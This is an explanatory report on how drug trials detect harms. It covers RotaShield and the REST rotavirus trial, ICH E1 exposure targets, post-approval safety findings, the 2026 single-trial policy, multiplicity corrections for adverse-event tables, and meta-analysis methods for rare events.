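In October 2018, an FDA advisory committee voted 10 to 9 in favour of softening or dropping the requirement for large trials after approval and looking for cardiovascular risk in studies before approval instead. BioCentury's *FDA panel backs shifting diabetes CV safety studies to premarket* (2018) attributes the close vote to a confusingly worded question rather than real disagreement. In March 2020, the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and published a draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). The agency explained that none of the completed trials had found an increased risk of ischaemic cardiovascular events (caused by blocked blood flow),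 and that some had found a reduction.

The draft has no fixed margin. It asks for at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug in phase 3, with 1,500 patients treated for at least a year and 500 for at least two years. At least 1,200 patients should be over 65 or have cardiovascular disease or moderate to severe kidney disease. If the patients on the drug and an equally large control group both had events at the rate in the lower-risk semaglutide trials, there would be about 64 events in total, half the number needed to exclude 1.8 with 90% power. The higher-risk patients would add events, but probably not enough to exclude 1.3. As of May 2026, the FDA still listed the document as a draft.

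Large cardiovascular trials of diabetes drugs have continued, partly because they can show a benefit. Ferruggia (2026) reported in *Recap* that the FDA had approved tirzepatide for reducing cardiovascular risk in high-risk adults with type 2 diabetes, based on a trial comparing it with dulaglutide. According to *Direction Preferring Confidence Intervals* (2024), that trial had 13,299 patients and found a hazard ratio of 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.01. This showed that tirzepatide was not unacceptably worse than dulaglutide, but not that it was better. Dulaglutide had outperformed placebo in an earlier trial.

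### RotaShield

RotaShield, which went on sale in the United States in 1998, was the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, a major cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 controls had intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. The rate in the vaccine group was 2.3 times the rate in the control group, but there were only six cases. Even if the vaccine did not affect the risk, at least five of the six cases would occur in the vaccine group about 39% of the time, because that group included about two-thirds of the infants.

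According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, RotaShield's package insert listed intussusception as a possible adverse event, and experts recommended monitoring for it. Less than a year after the vaccine was introduced, 15 spontaneous reports led officials to suspend vaccination, and a national case-control study then found an increased risk. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999.

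In *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008) put the excess at about 1 case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the vaccine would have caused only about one of the five cases in the trials. The trial results were in the right direction, but probably largely by chance.

### The REST trial

Merck was already testing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, when RotaShield's problem emerged. It designed the Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial (REST) mainly to look for intussusception. Heyse and colleagues, who worked on the trial, assumed a background rate of 50 cases per 100,000 infant-years. This is about 1.4 cases per 10,000 infants over the roughly 102 days of planned follow-up after the three doses. Detecting an excess of 1 in 10,000 would take about 300,000 infants per group, by the formula for two groups.

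REST needed fewer infants because its designers knew that most intussusception cases after RotaShield had occurred within a week of a dose. They therefore compared cases in the first 7 days after vaccination with placebo cases over 42 days, adjusting for the difference in time. They also compared the two groups over the full 42 days. Infants received their first dose at 6 to 12 weeks of age, before the background rate rises steeply.

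The analysis used only the split of cases between the groups. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by R and the groups have equal follow-up, each case has a probability of R/(1 + R) of being in the vaccine group. This probability is 1/2 for a harmless vaccine and 10/11 for one that multiplies the risk by ten. An independent board learned which group each confirmed case belonged to and checked the totals against preset limits. For example, six vaccine cases and no placebo cases would cross the 42-day limit, because the probability of that split with a harmless vaccine is only 1/64.

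To succeed, the trial had to stay within these limits and finish with an upper bound of 10 or less on the relative risk. Its designers chose such a high bound because they expected only about eight cases among the first 60,000 infants. With eight cases, the trial could succeed only if at most four were in the vaccine group. If the results were inconclusive after 60,000 infants, the trial would enroll more in groups of 10,000, up to a total of 100,000.

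In simulations, a trial of a harmless vaccine had a 94% chance of success and a 6% chance of being stopped by mistake. A trial of a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk would have crossed a safety limit 85% or 91% of the time, depending on which of two studies the pattern came from.

The trial ran for four years at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. Staff contacted families on days 7, 14 and 42 after each dose and completed safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of infants. The data from the first 60,000 infants did not meet the final criterion, so the trial continued enrolling until it had about 70,000.

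*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) compares 34,035 vaccinated infants with 34,003 who received placebo. Intussusception occurred in six vaccinated infants and five in the placebo group within 42 days of a dose, and in 12 and 15 within a year of the first dose. The relative risk for the 42-day period was 1.6 (confidence interval 0.4 to 6.4) after adjustment for the trial's option to stop or expand. The simple ratio of cases is 1.2.

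REST was good evidence against a risk concentrated in the first week, like RotaShield's, but much weaker evidence against an excess spread over six weeks. At the upper bound of 6.4, the vaccine would cause nearly 8 extra cases per 10,000 infants, several times RotaShield's estimated excess.

The trial also had almost no chance of detecting a much smaller risk. Surveillance after approval found 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 infants who received RotaTeq or a similar vaccine, Rotarix, according to NEJM Journal Watch. At those rates, REST's vaccinated infants would have had between 0.3 and 2 extra cases. A comparison over the same 102 days would need about 740,000 infants per group to detect the higher risk with 80% power, and about 23 million per group to detect the lower one.

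## How many patients are treated before a drug is approved

REST enrolled about 70,000 infants because of a particular danger seen with an earlier vaccine. Without such a warning, companies usually test a drug on far fewer people. For long-term treatments, the main international standard is ICH E1, a guideline that regulators and industry associations from the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on in 1994. The full text is in FDA's *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guideline on Extent of Population Exposure* (1995), and EMA's *ICH E1 Population exposure* still lists it as current.

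### What the ICH E1 numbers can exclude

E1 covers drugs that patients take for more than six months, continuously or intermittently, for conditions that are not life-threatening. It recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug before approval, including those who take it only briefly. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and at least 100 for a year, at the doses intended for ordinary use.

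The table applies the rule of three to each number. The last column gives the chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 reaction if everyone counted in the row takes the drug long enough that the reaction could develop.

| People treated | Upper bound if nobody has the event | Cases among 2 million users at that bound | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 in all | 1 in 500 | 4,000 | 78% |
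| 600 for six months | 1 in 200 | 10,000 | 45% |
| 300 for six months | 1 in 100 | 20,000 | 26% |
| 100 for a year | 1 in 33 | 60,000 | 10% |

The bottom row matches the figure in the E1 guideline, which treats a year without a serious adverse event in 100 patients as reasonable assurance that the true one-year incidence is no more than 3%. The exact bound is 2.95%, and a single case would raise it to about 4.7%.

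Under the E1 guideline, trials should measure short-term events well if the events affect about 1% of patients within three months. Among 1,500 patients, such an event would occur about 15 times, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.6%. Companies are not expected to characterise events that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. The fatal reaction in the opening example is ten times rarer, at 1 in 10,000, so there would be only a 14% chance of seeing even one death from it among 1,500 patients.

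Japan accepted between 500 and 1,500 patients when the guideline came out, because companies there had to monitor new drugs after approval. The number depended on what was already known about the drug and its class. If none of 500 patients has a particular event, the upper bound on its rate is 1 in 167.

### When harms appear

The guideline sets separate targets for six months and a year because harms appear at different times. The evidence available when it was written suggested that most adverse events first occur, and are most frequent, in the first few months of treatment. Six months of treatment should therefore show whether the more common events become more or less frequent, and should reveal delayed events that affect between 0.5% and 5% of patients. If an event affects 0.5% of patients, a group of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one case, and a group of 300 has a 78% chance.

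The one-year group is included because some serious harms begin only after six months. The drafters had little data on how common such harms are, and they say they chose 100 patients largely by judgement. Companies can usually apply for approval with six-month data. The United States and Japan require the one-year data before approval, but the European Union allows companies to submit them afterwards.

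The one-year data are weak because they cover few patients and come from long-term studies, which often have no concurrent control group.

### Exceptions to the standard numbers

A company needs to treat more patients, or treat them for longer, if animal studies, related drugs, or the way the body processes the drug give reason to expect harms that appear late or worsen over time. It also needs more long-term data when it must measure how often a specific rare reaction occurs, for example because similar drugs cause it or a worrying case turned up in an early trial.

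E1 also allows for larger safety databases when a drug brings only a small benefit, when researchers have measured the benefit only indirectly, or when few of the people treated will benefit, as with some preventive drugs for healthy people. Suppose a preventive drug prevents a serious illness in 1 in 100 users. An equally severe harm in 1 in 500 users would cancel a fifth of that benefit, and seeing no cases in 1,500 patients would barely rule it out.

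If a drug might add to an already high rate of illness or death, the trials may need enough power to detect a specified increase over the background rate. For example, the FDA's 2020 draft guidance on diabetes drugs recommends treating 15 times as many patients for one year as E1 recommends.

Fewer patients may be acceptable if the disease is rare. The guideline does not apply to short-term treatments or to drugs for life-threatening conditions.

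### How many people companies actually study

*Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) examined 200 medicines with new active substances that the European Union approved centrally between 2000 and 2010. It used public assessment reports to count everyone who had received at least one dose before approval, including healthy volunteers. The last column of the table below adds the rule-of-three bound for the median medicine.

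| Type of medicine | Number of medicines | Median number of people | Range of the middle half | Upper bound if nobody has the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, long-term use | 84 | 2,338 | 1,462–4,135 | 1 in 780 |
| Standard, intermediate use | 27 | 878 | 513–1,559 | 1 in 290 |
| Standard, short-term use | 50 | 1,315 | 609–2,420 | 1 in 440 |
| All standard medicines | 161 | 1,708 | 968–3,195 | 1 in 570 |
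| Orphan medicines | 39 | 438 | 132–915 | 1 in 150 |

Only about a quarter of the standard medicines had been tested in at least 3,000 people before approval, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 reaction. Most of the intermediate-use medicines were cancer drugs. The number of people studied per medicine had grown little over time. An earlier British study found a median of 1,480 people for successful applications between 1987 and 1989.

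Of the 84 medicines for long-term use, 69 (82%) met the six-month target and had at least 1,000 people in total. Sixty-seven (80%) met the one-year target. Compliance with the one-year target may have been higher, because 10 of the 17 medicines counted as failing it had no usable one-year figure in their assessment reports.

Duijnhoven and colleagues consider the long-term targets too low and propose 1,000 to 1,500 patients instead. With 1,000 patients treated for a year, the upper bound on the risk of an event that no patient had would fall from 3% to 0.3%. Only 25 of the 84 medicines had more than 1,000. They see studies after approval as more practical than pre-approval trials large enough to find every important harm, because such trials would delay treatment and cost a great deal.

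Six of the 200 medicines later left the market or had their authorisation suspended. The median number of people who had taken each medicine before approval was 2,161 for these six and 1,694 for the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and six cases are too few to show whether larger safety databases prevent withdrawals. Companies may also study a drug in more people when they already suspect a problem.

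Newer figures are mostly for the number of studies, not the number of people in them. Kaplan found that the number of studies supporting each new US drug has fallen steadily since 2016. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* cites an estimate that 66% of the new molecular entities the FDA's drug centre approved in 2024 relied on a single trial. Neither figure shows that fewer people took the drugs, because one large trial can include more patients than two small ones.

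### Safety problems found after approval

Downing and colleagues (2017) measured how often serious safety problems emerge once a drug is on sale. The FDA approved 222 novel drugs from 2001 to 2010, and the study followed all of them until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent warnings on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications to the public.

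Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that 32% of the drugs had at least one such event. There were 123 events: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. Fricker, a reporter for the cancer news site ecancer, writes that the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and that 30.8% of drugs had an event within ten years.

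Events were more common among biologics (drugs made from living cells or organisms), psychiatric drugs, drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline and drugs given accelerated approval. Accelerated approval is based on an indirect measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. These associations do not prove that faster review caused the problems. Doctors may also watch some kinds of drugs more closely than others.

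Trials can miss harms for reasons other than chance, so the 32% does not measure how often they miss a rare reaction by chance. Some harms take years to develop, and others affect patients whom the trials excluded. The Hospitalist reports the researchers' observation that most pivotal trials, the main basis for approval, enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A new warning also does not mean that approval was a mistake, and only 3 of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons.

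Other studies give different rates, largely because they count different events. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, of which 36 (69%) had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. But 33 had additions to the "warnings and precautions" section of the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Six had new boxed warnings, four had safety communications and two left the market for safety reasons, so at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) would qualify under Downing's definition.

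An older study, summarised in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, estimated that a drug had a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* also found that warnings accumulated after approval, some five or more years later, although the increase slowed with time.

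Withdrawals are rarer, but they often involve the kinds of harm that small trials miss. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) identified 166 drugs removed from the US market between 1955 and 2026. Manufacturers discontinued 88 and the FDA withdrew 78. Damage to the liver, heart or blood was a frequent reason for removal.

### The case for and against a single pivotal trial

The FDA's February 2026 decision to require only one pivotal trial by default could mean that fewer people take a drug before it is approved. Prasad and Makary argue that a second trial made more sense when scientists knew less about how drugs work. Companies can now often show that a drug hits its intended target and changes the course of the disease, which makes a false positive less likely. Repeating a trial does not fix a poor control group or a badly chosen outcome. Reviewers with only one trial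 to assess can examine it more closely. A pivotal trial may cost $30 million to $150 million and take years.

These arguments are stronger for benefits than for harms. Knowing how a drug treats a disease does little to reveal idiosyncratic reactions, which by definition cannot be predicted from the drug's known pharmacology. Prasad and Makary correctly point out that many drugs the FDA approved under the two-trial default later proved to have serious safety problems. But even two trials of ordinary size leave most rare reactions undetected, so these problems do not show that the second trial added nothing.

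In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked what data supported the change and whether anyone besides its two authors was consulted. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the general approach reasonable and noted that more than half of approvals already rested on one trial. But he objected that the article announcing the policy was too short to set it out and gave no details of the promised monitoring after approval. An unnamed industry expert said the policy should be reversed if safety problems increased.

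Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, told BioSpace that drugs in fields outside cancer have traditionally needed two trials because the patient populations in those fields are much larger. Singh said even one large trial might not show all the benefits and risks of a drug for diabetes or high cholesterol.

### What one trial would do to safety databases

Suppose 300 people take a drug in early trials and 600 take it in each of two phase 3 trials, for a total of 1,500. Without the second phase 3 trial, the total is 900, and the upper bound for an event that nobody had rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 300. The effect on detection depends on how rare the reaction is:

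| True rate of the reaction | Chance of at least one case in 1,500 people | Chance of at least one case in 900 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 9% |

The loss is greatest for reactions that affect around 1 in 1,000 patients. Either way, more common reactions would appear and the trials would probably miss much rarer ones. A second trial can also include different patients, such as people who already take several other drugs, and so reveal harms that a repeat of the first trial would not.

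A company can avoid this loss by enlarging the remaining trial, and for drugs meant for long-term use, E1's total of 1,500 applies however many trials there are. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (draft guidance, June 2026) refers companies to E1 and warns that a trial large enough to prove a benefit may be too small or too short to establish safety, in which case the company may need a larger, longer or additional trial. Reviewers may also recommend a second trial if the participants in the first do not represent the people expected to use the drug, but the company can propose a better single trial instead.

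According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the draft guidance may shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. If so, the size of safety databases will depend partly on how often reviewers are willing to ask for one on safety grounds alone.

### The policy in late 2026

Prasad and Makary had both left the FDA by June 2026, and Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026) says their initiative had lost its two most prominent advocates. The draft guidance still kept the single-trial default. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) says the draft largely restates existing practice, although the FDA dropped an earlier statement that two trials provide more convincing evidence than one.

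In July, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas told a member of Congress that two other journal articles by Prasad and Makary were not FDA policy. *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026) does not discuss the single-trial article. In August, FDA still listed the guidance as a draft "not for implementation", with comments due by 22 September.

The agency's leadership has since changed again. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported on 1 December that Brenner would return as acting head and that some analysts expected no permanent commissioner during the rest of President Trump's term. The single-trial default therefore appears to stand, but it rests on a non-binding draft that a later commissioner could revise. Even then, the FDA could approve drugs based on one trial and confirmatory evidence, as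 US law has allowed since 1997.

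## False alarms in trial tables of adverse events

Reviewers must recognise a drug's harms among all the other illnesses that patients report. They usually work from a table with one row for each kind of adverse event and one column for each treatment group. A single trial can produce several hundred kinds of event that nobody specified in advance, according to *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* (de Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues, 2024). With so many rows, a few will look alarming by chance. The way the rows are defined can also hide a real harm.

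### From complaints to counts

Patients and doctors describe events in their own words. Coders match each description to a preferred term in MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, so "threw up blood" becomes "haematemesis". MedDRA groups preferred terms into high-level terms, then into high-level group terms, and then into system organ classes, such as gastrointestinal disorders. For each term, analysts usually count the patients in each trial group who had the event at least once, so a patient with fifty headaches counts the same as a patient with one.

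Coding adverse events involves judgement. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026) describes a project that used a language model to extract side effects from product information and convert them to MedDRA terms. It cautions that some side effects were matched only to the closest available term, and that the body system assigned to a term may not be its official primary one.

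The choice of rows in a table of adverse events can determine whether a harm is visible. In the invented trial below, a drug causes bleeding in the stomach and bowel, and each patient who bleeds is recorded under only one of five bleeding terms. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug has no effect. A difference is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

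| Row in the table | Drug (1,000 patients) | Placebo (1,000 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastrointestinal haemorrhage | 4 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Gastric haemorrhage | 4 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Haematemesis | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Melaena (black stools from digested blood) | 4 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Rectal haemorrhage | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Any of the five | 18 | 4 | 0.004 |
| Any gastrointestinal disorder | 318 | 304 | 0.50 |

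None of the five terms is close to significance alone, but together they are strong evidence of harm. *CTG-DB* (2026), which describes a database built from the US trial registry, combines several haemorrhage terms into one event for this reason. Counting every gastrointestinal disorder dilutes the difference again, because 300 patients in each group had nausea, diarrhoea or another common complaint.

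An analyst who tries many groupings and reports the most striking one will produce extra false alarms. Researchers generally agree that the groupings should be fixed before the analysis starts, as de Abreu Nunes and colleagues note.

### Testing hundreds of terms

Suppose a harmless drug's table has 500 terms, and an analyst tests each at the 5% level. If every test had exactly a 5% chance of a false positive, there would be 25 false positives on average. About half of them would suggest that the drug causes an event, and the rest that it prevents one.

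The actual number of false positives is usually lower because most terms have few cases. With equal groups and a harmless drug, each case is equally likely to be in either group. Five cases all fall in the same group with probability 2/32, or 6.3%, so a term with five cases or fewer cannot be significant at the 5% level. With ten cases, only a split of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 is significant, and the false-positive rate is 2.1%. With 20 cases, the rate is 4.1%. If 400 of the 500 terms have at most five cases, 60 have ten and 40 have 20, the analyst should expect about three false positives instead of 25.

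The same arithmetic makes these tests nearly useless for rare harms. Five cases of liver failure on the drug and none on placebo would not be statistically significant, but even two cases could be strong evidence of harm because liver failure so rarely occurs without a drug. Many companies therefore sort events into three tiers. Tier 1 events are suspected in advance and get their own planned analysis, tier 2 events are common enough for routine comparison, and tier 3 events are rare and reviewed case by case by experts.

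The simplest remedy for false positives is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive across the whole table, known as the family-wise error rate, at or below 5%. With 500 terms, each p-value has to be below 0.0001. A term with no cases on placebo would need at least 15 on the drug, and the combined bleeding row in the invented trial would not meet the threshold.

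### One vaccine trial, analysed several ways

Statisticians have tried many alternatives on the same real data, from a trial of a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (MMRV). Grieve reproduces the full table in *Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance*. The table lists 40 events in eight body systems and compares 148 toddlers who received MMRV with 132 who received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine first and the varicella vaccine 42 days later.

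Four events had p-values below 0.05, and all four were more common after MMRV: irritability (0.0025), rash (0.021), diarrhoea (0.029) and a measles-like rash (0.039). The Bonferroni threshold for 40 tests is 0.00125, so none of the four would be significant after correction.

Zhu and Guo (2017), in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data*, describe a less conservative correction by Tarone. It counts only the events with enough cases to pass the corrected threshold under some split between the trial arms. That leaves 16 of the 40 events, so the threshold rises to about 0.0031 and irritability passes. Zhu and Guo's own procedures gain further power by using all the p-values that each event could produce, not only the smallest.

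### Controlling the false discovery rate

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged events that are false positives. A reviewer who plans to investigate every flag may accept one false flag in ten, which permits a looser threshold than trying to avoid any false flag at all. The standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

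p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × q

where q is the accepted false discovery rate. It then flags the k events with the smallest p-values. An event's adjusted p-value is the lowest q at which the procedure would flag it. For irritability this is 40 × 0.0025, or 0.10.

*Use of the false discovery rate for evaluating clinical safety data* (Mehrotra and Heyse, 2004) added body systems to the adjustment. Its "double" procedure represents each body system by its smallest p-value, adjusts these p-values across systems, and then adjusts those of individual events within each system. An event is flagged only if it passes both thresholds. According to the software company JMP, the procedure needs simulations to control the false discovery rate, and a later revision by Mehrotra and Adewale avoids them by making three adjustments.

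Fries, Li and Sanchez-Kam (2017), in *Type-1 Error Control in Safety Signal Detection in Clinical Trial Data*, set out the revised steps:

1. Adjust the p-values within each body system, and take the smallest adjusted value as that system's score.
2. Adjust the scores across body systems, and flag the systems that pass the threshold.
3. Pool the original p-values from the flagged systems, adjust them together, and flag the events that pass.

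The table applies the first two steps to the three body systems with the lowest scores in the MMRV trial.

| Body system | Events | Smallest p-value | Score after step 1 | Score after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irritability, insomnia and crying | 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.06 |
| Skin | 9 | 0.021 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Digestive | 7 | 0.029 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

At a threshold of 10%, only the top system passes, and step 3 flags only irritability. At 5%, the procedure flags nothing. Irritability is flagged partly because its system contains only two other events. If the system had contained ten others that showed no difference, irritability's score would have been at least 0.0275 after step 1 and 0.22 after step 2. Whether an event is flagged can therefore depend on an arbitrary feature of the dictionary, the number of events it groups into each system.

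Small counts also cause problems for false discovery rate procedures. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is too strict when the p-values come from counts, and *DiscreteFDR* (2019) presents software to correct it.

### The Berry and Berry model

Berry and Berry's 2004 model estimates the probability that the vaccine raises the odds of each event. The log odds of an event are γ in the control group and γ + θ in the vaccine group, so θ is the log odds ratio, and θ = 0 means that the vaccine has no effect on the event.

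The model has three levels. At the level of individual events, θ is exactly zero with probability π, and otherwise comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². At the second level, each body system has its own π, μ and σ². At the top level, these values come from distributions shared by the whole trial. All three levels are fitted together, using broad priors.

Events in the same system therefore affect one another's estimates, which statisticians call borrowing strength. If several skin events are more common in the vaccine group, the model treats an increase in another skin event as more credible. If most skin events show no difference, it pulls an isolated increase towards zero. (Statisticians use a related kind of shrinkage on databases of spontaneous reports.)

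The table shows some of the results Grieve gives for the MMRV trial. The last column is for a simpler version of the model, in which θ cannot be exactly zero.

| Event | MMRV (148) | Control (132) | p-value | Probability of an increase | Same, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irritability | 75 | 43 | 0.0025 | 98% | 99.9% |
| Rash | 13 | 3 | 0.021 | 58% | 99.7% |
| Diarrhoea | 24 | 10 | 0.029 | 52% | 98.7% |
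| Measles-like rash | 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 33% | 97.6% |
| Crying | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 34% | 86% |
| Fungal infection | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 14% | 83% |
| Constipation | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3% | 78% |

The last three events have identical counts, but crying gets a much higher probability than constipation because it is in the same body system as irritability. Allowing for an effect of exactly zero makes an even bigger difference. With a cut-off of 95%, the full model flags only irritability, while the simpler version without this option flags five events, including fatigue.

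The revised double procedure and the full model both leave rash unflagged, which is probably a mistake. CDC's *MMRV Vaccine Safety Studies* reports that two events, rash and a fever of at least 102°F (39°C), were more common after MMRV than after separate injections in studies done before the vaccine was licensed. Irritability was not one of them. The smaller trial made a slightly different comparison, so the irritability flag may still have been correct. Unadjusted testing would have flagged the rash, despite its false positives.

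### Performance in simulations

One trial cannot show how often a method gives a wrong result. In *A Comparison of Some Methods for Detection of Safety Signals*, Carragher (2015) simulated trials with 45 types of adverse event in eight body systems, where the treatment increased the rate of nine types. The table gives totals for 500 simulated trials with 450 patients per group, so there were 4,500 real increases to find.

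| Method | Real increases flagged | Real increases missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 4,374 | 126 | 682 |
| Bonferroni | 3,258 | 1,242 | 12 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4,022 | 478 | 114 |
| Double false discovery rate (revised version) | 4,317 | 183 | 72 |
| Berry and Berry | 4,303 | 197 | 9 |

The two methods that use body systems found almost as many real increases as unadjusted testing, with far fewer false flags. However, the simulation favored them because seven of the nine increases were in one body system. Carragher found smaller differences between methods when the events were unrelated. The events were also common, affecting roughly 5–12% of control patients, so the results do not show that either method can find rare harms. Both versions of the double procedure first discard events with very few cases.

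### Whether to test at all

Some statisticians prefer not to run significance tests on safety tables, because trials have little power to detect most harms and readers may mistake a non-significant result for evidence of safety. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* (Phillips, Hazell and colleagues, 2019) cites a trial of the drug clopidogrel that reported no significant increase in adverse events but had only 13% power to detect a difference of the size it observed. Correcting for hundreds of tests would reduce the power further. ICH E9, the international guideline on trial statistics, emphasises descriptive statistics, confidence intervals and graphs, and states that missed harms are usually more worrying than false alarms.

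The reply is that reviewers who scan a long table by eye also choose which differences to take seriously, but with unknown error rates. Confidence intervals do not solve this. Mehrotra and Heyse point out that picking out the intervals that exclude "no difference" produces just as many false positives. De Abreu Nunes and colleagues propose treating the analysis as signal detection, in which a flag leads to further investigation and the lack of one is not taken to show that the drug is safe. This answers the objection about power as long as readers interpret the results that way.

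Fries and colleagues give an example in which adjustment seems to have helped. In a pooled analysis of vaccine trials, rheumatoid arthritis was the only one of 40 events with a significant increase, and the revised double procedure no longer flagged it. A later trial with about 4,000 participants had two cases in each group. Four cases are weak evidence against a real increase, because even if the vaccine doubled the risk, there would be about a 41% chance that two or fewer of them would be in the vaccine group.

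### What trial reports do

Phillips and colleagues reviewed reports of 184 drug trials published in four leading medical journals in 2015 and 2016. Of these reports, 47% gave p-values for harms, but only three adjusted for multiple testing. Two of those three corrected for the number of treatment groups compared, not for the number of events. No report used a signal detection method. Only about a quarter named MedDRA as their dictionary, and 89% printed just a subset of the events collected, often chosen by a frequency cut-off that would remove rare harms.

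Better methods have existed for years. De Abreu Nunes and colleagues found 18 methods that use groups of events, but little evidence that trial statisticians apply them. Several have been evaluated only by their inventors, and there is no agreed way to choose a threshold. Fries and colleagues add that statisticians have little time because work on benefits comes first. Phillips and Cornelius (2025), in *Trials special series*, still describe the analysis of harms as rudimentary.

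### Regulators' advice on aggregate analysis

Companies also have to look for harms while a trial is running. In December 2025, FDA (2025) announced final guidance on safety reporting during trials, replacing a 2021 draft. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that the guidance clarifies how companies should analyse events in aggregate and what a safety surveillance plan should contain. It also covers how unblinding the safety data can affect a trial's integrity.

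In *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide*, Ball explains that companies need an aggregate analysis when a serious event is common among the patients even without the drug, or when a known serious reaction may be occurring more often than the company's documents for investigators state. Ball objects that ICH guidance offers only high-level principles for analysing such events in an ongoing trial and leaves the technical details to companies. European regulators prefer to receive every individual report of an unexpected serious reaction that either the investigator or the company suspects, partly because they worry that companies might miss a signal.

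*Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies* (2025) turns the approach in the FDA's 2021 draft into a statistical model that compares event rates in an ongoing trial with a background rate estimated from earlier trials. If the new trial enrols sicker or healthier people than the earlier ones did, the comparison could raise a false alarm or conceal a real increase.

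## Combining trials to find rare harms and the rosiglitazone dispute

Many drugs go through dozens of trials, each too small to reveal a moderate increase in a serious event. A meta-analysis combines their results. Detecting a rise in the yearly heart attack risk from 5 to 6 in 1,000 takes about 85,900 patients per group, or roughly 29 trials with 3,000 patients per group. But when events are rare, the result can depend on how the analyst combines the trials, and the best-known example is the diabetes drug rosiglitazone.

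### Why raw totals can mislead

Simply adding up the events and patients from all the trials can reverse the apparent effect of a drug. In the invented example below, the drug group has the higher risk in each of the two trials but the lower risk when their totals are combined.

| | Drug | Control | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trial, low-risk patients | 6 of 3,000 (0.20%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.10%) | 2.0 |
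| Long trial, high-risk patients | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 1.5 |
| Raw totals | 21 of 4,000 (0.53%) | 21 of 3,000 (0.70%) | 0.75 |

Most patients on the drug were in the short trial, where few people had the event, and most control patients were in the long one. Random assignment makes patients on the drug comparable with control patients only within the same trial. Drug trials often have groups of unequal size, for example because a company tests several doses against a single control group.

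### Methods for sparse data

The usual remedy is to compare the groups within each trial first and then combine the comparisons. The Peto method starts from the number of events the drug group would have if the drug had no effect. In the short trial, three-quarters of the patients took the drug, so they should have had three-quarters of the 7 events, or 5.25. They had 6. In the long trial they should have had a third of the 35 events, or 11.67, and they had 15. If O is the observed number and E the expected number, the pooled odds ratio (OR) is given by

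ln OR = Σ(O − E) / ΣV

For rare events, V is roughly m × f × (1 − f), where m is the trial's total number of events and f is the fraction of its patients on the drug. Here Σ(O − E) is 4.08 and ΣV is 9.09, so the odds ratio is 1.57, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 3.0. According to *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the method performs best when fewer than 1% of patients have the event, the groups are similar in size and the effect is not large.

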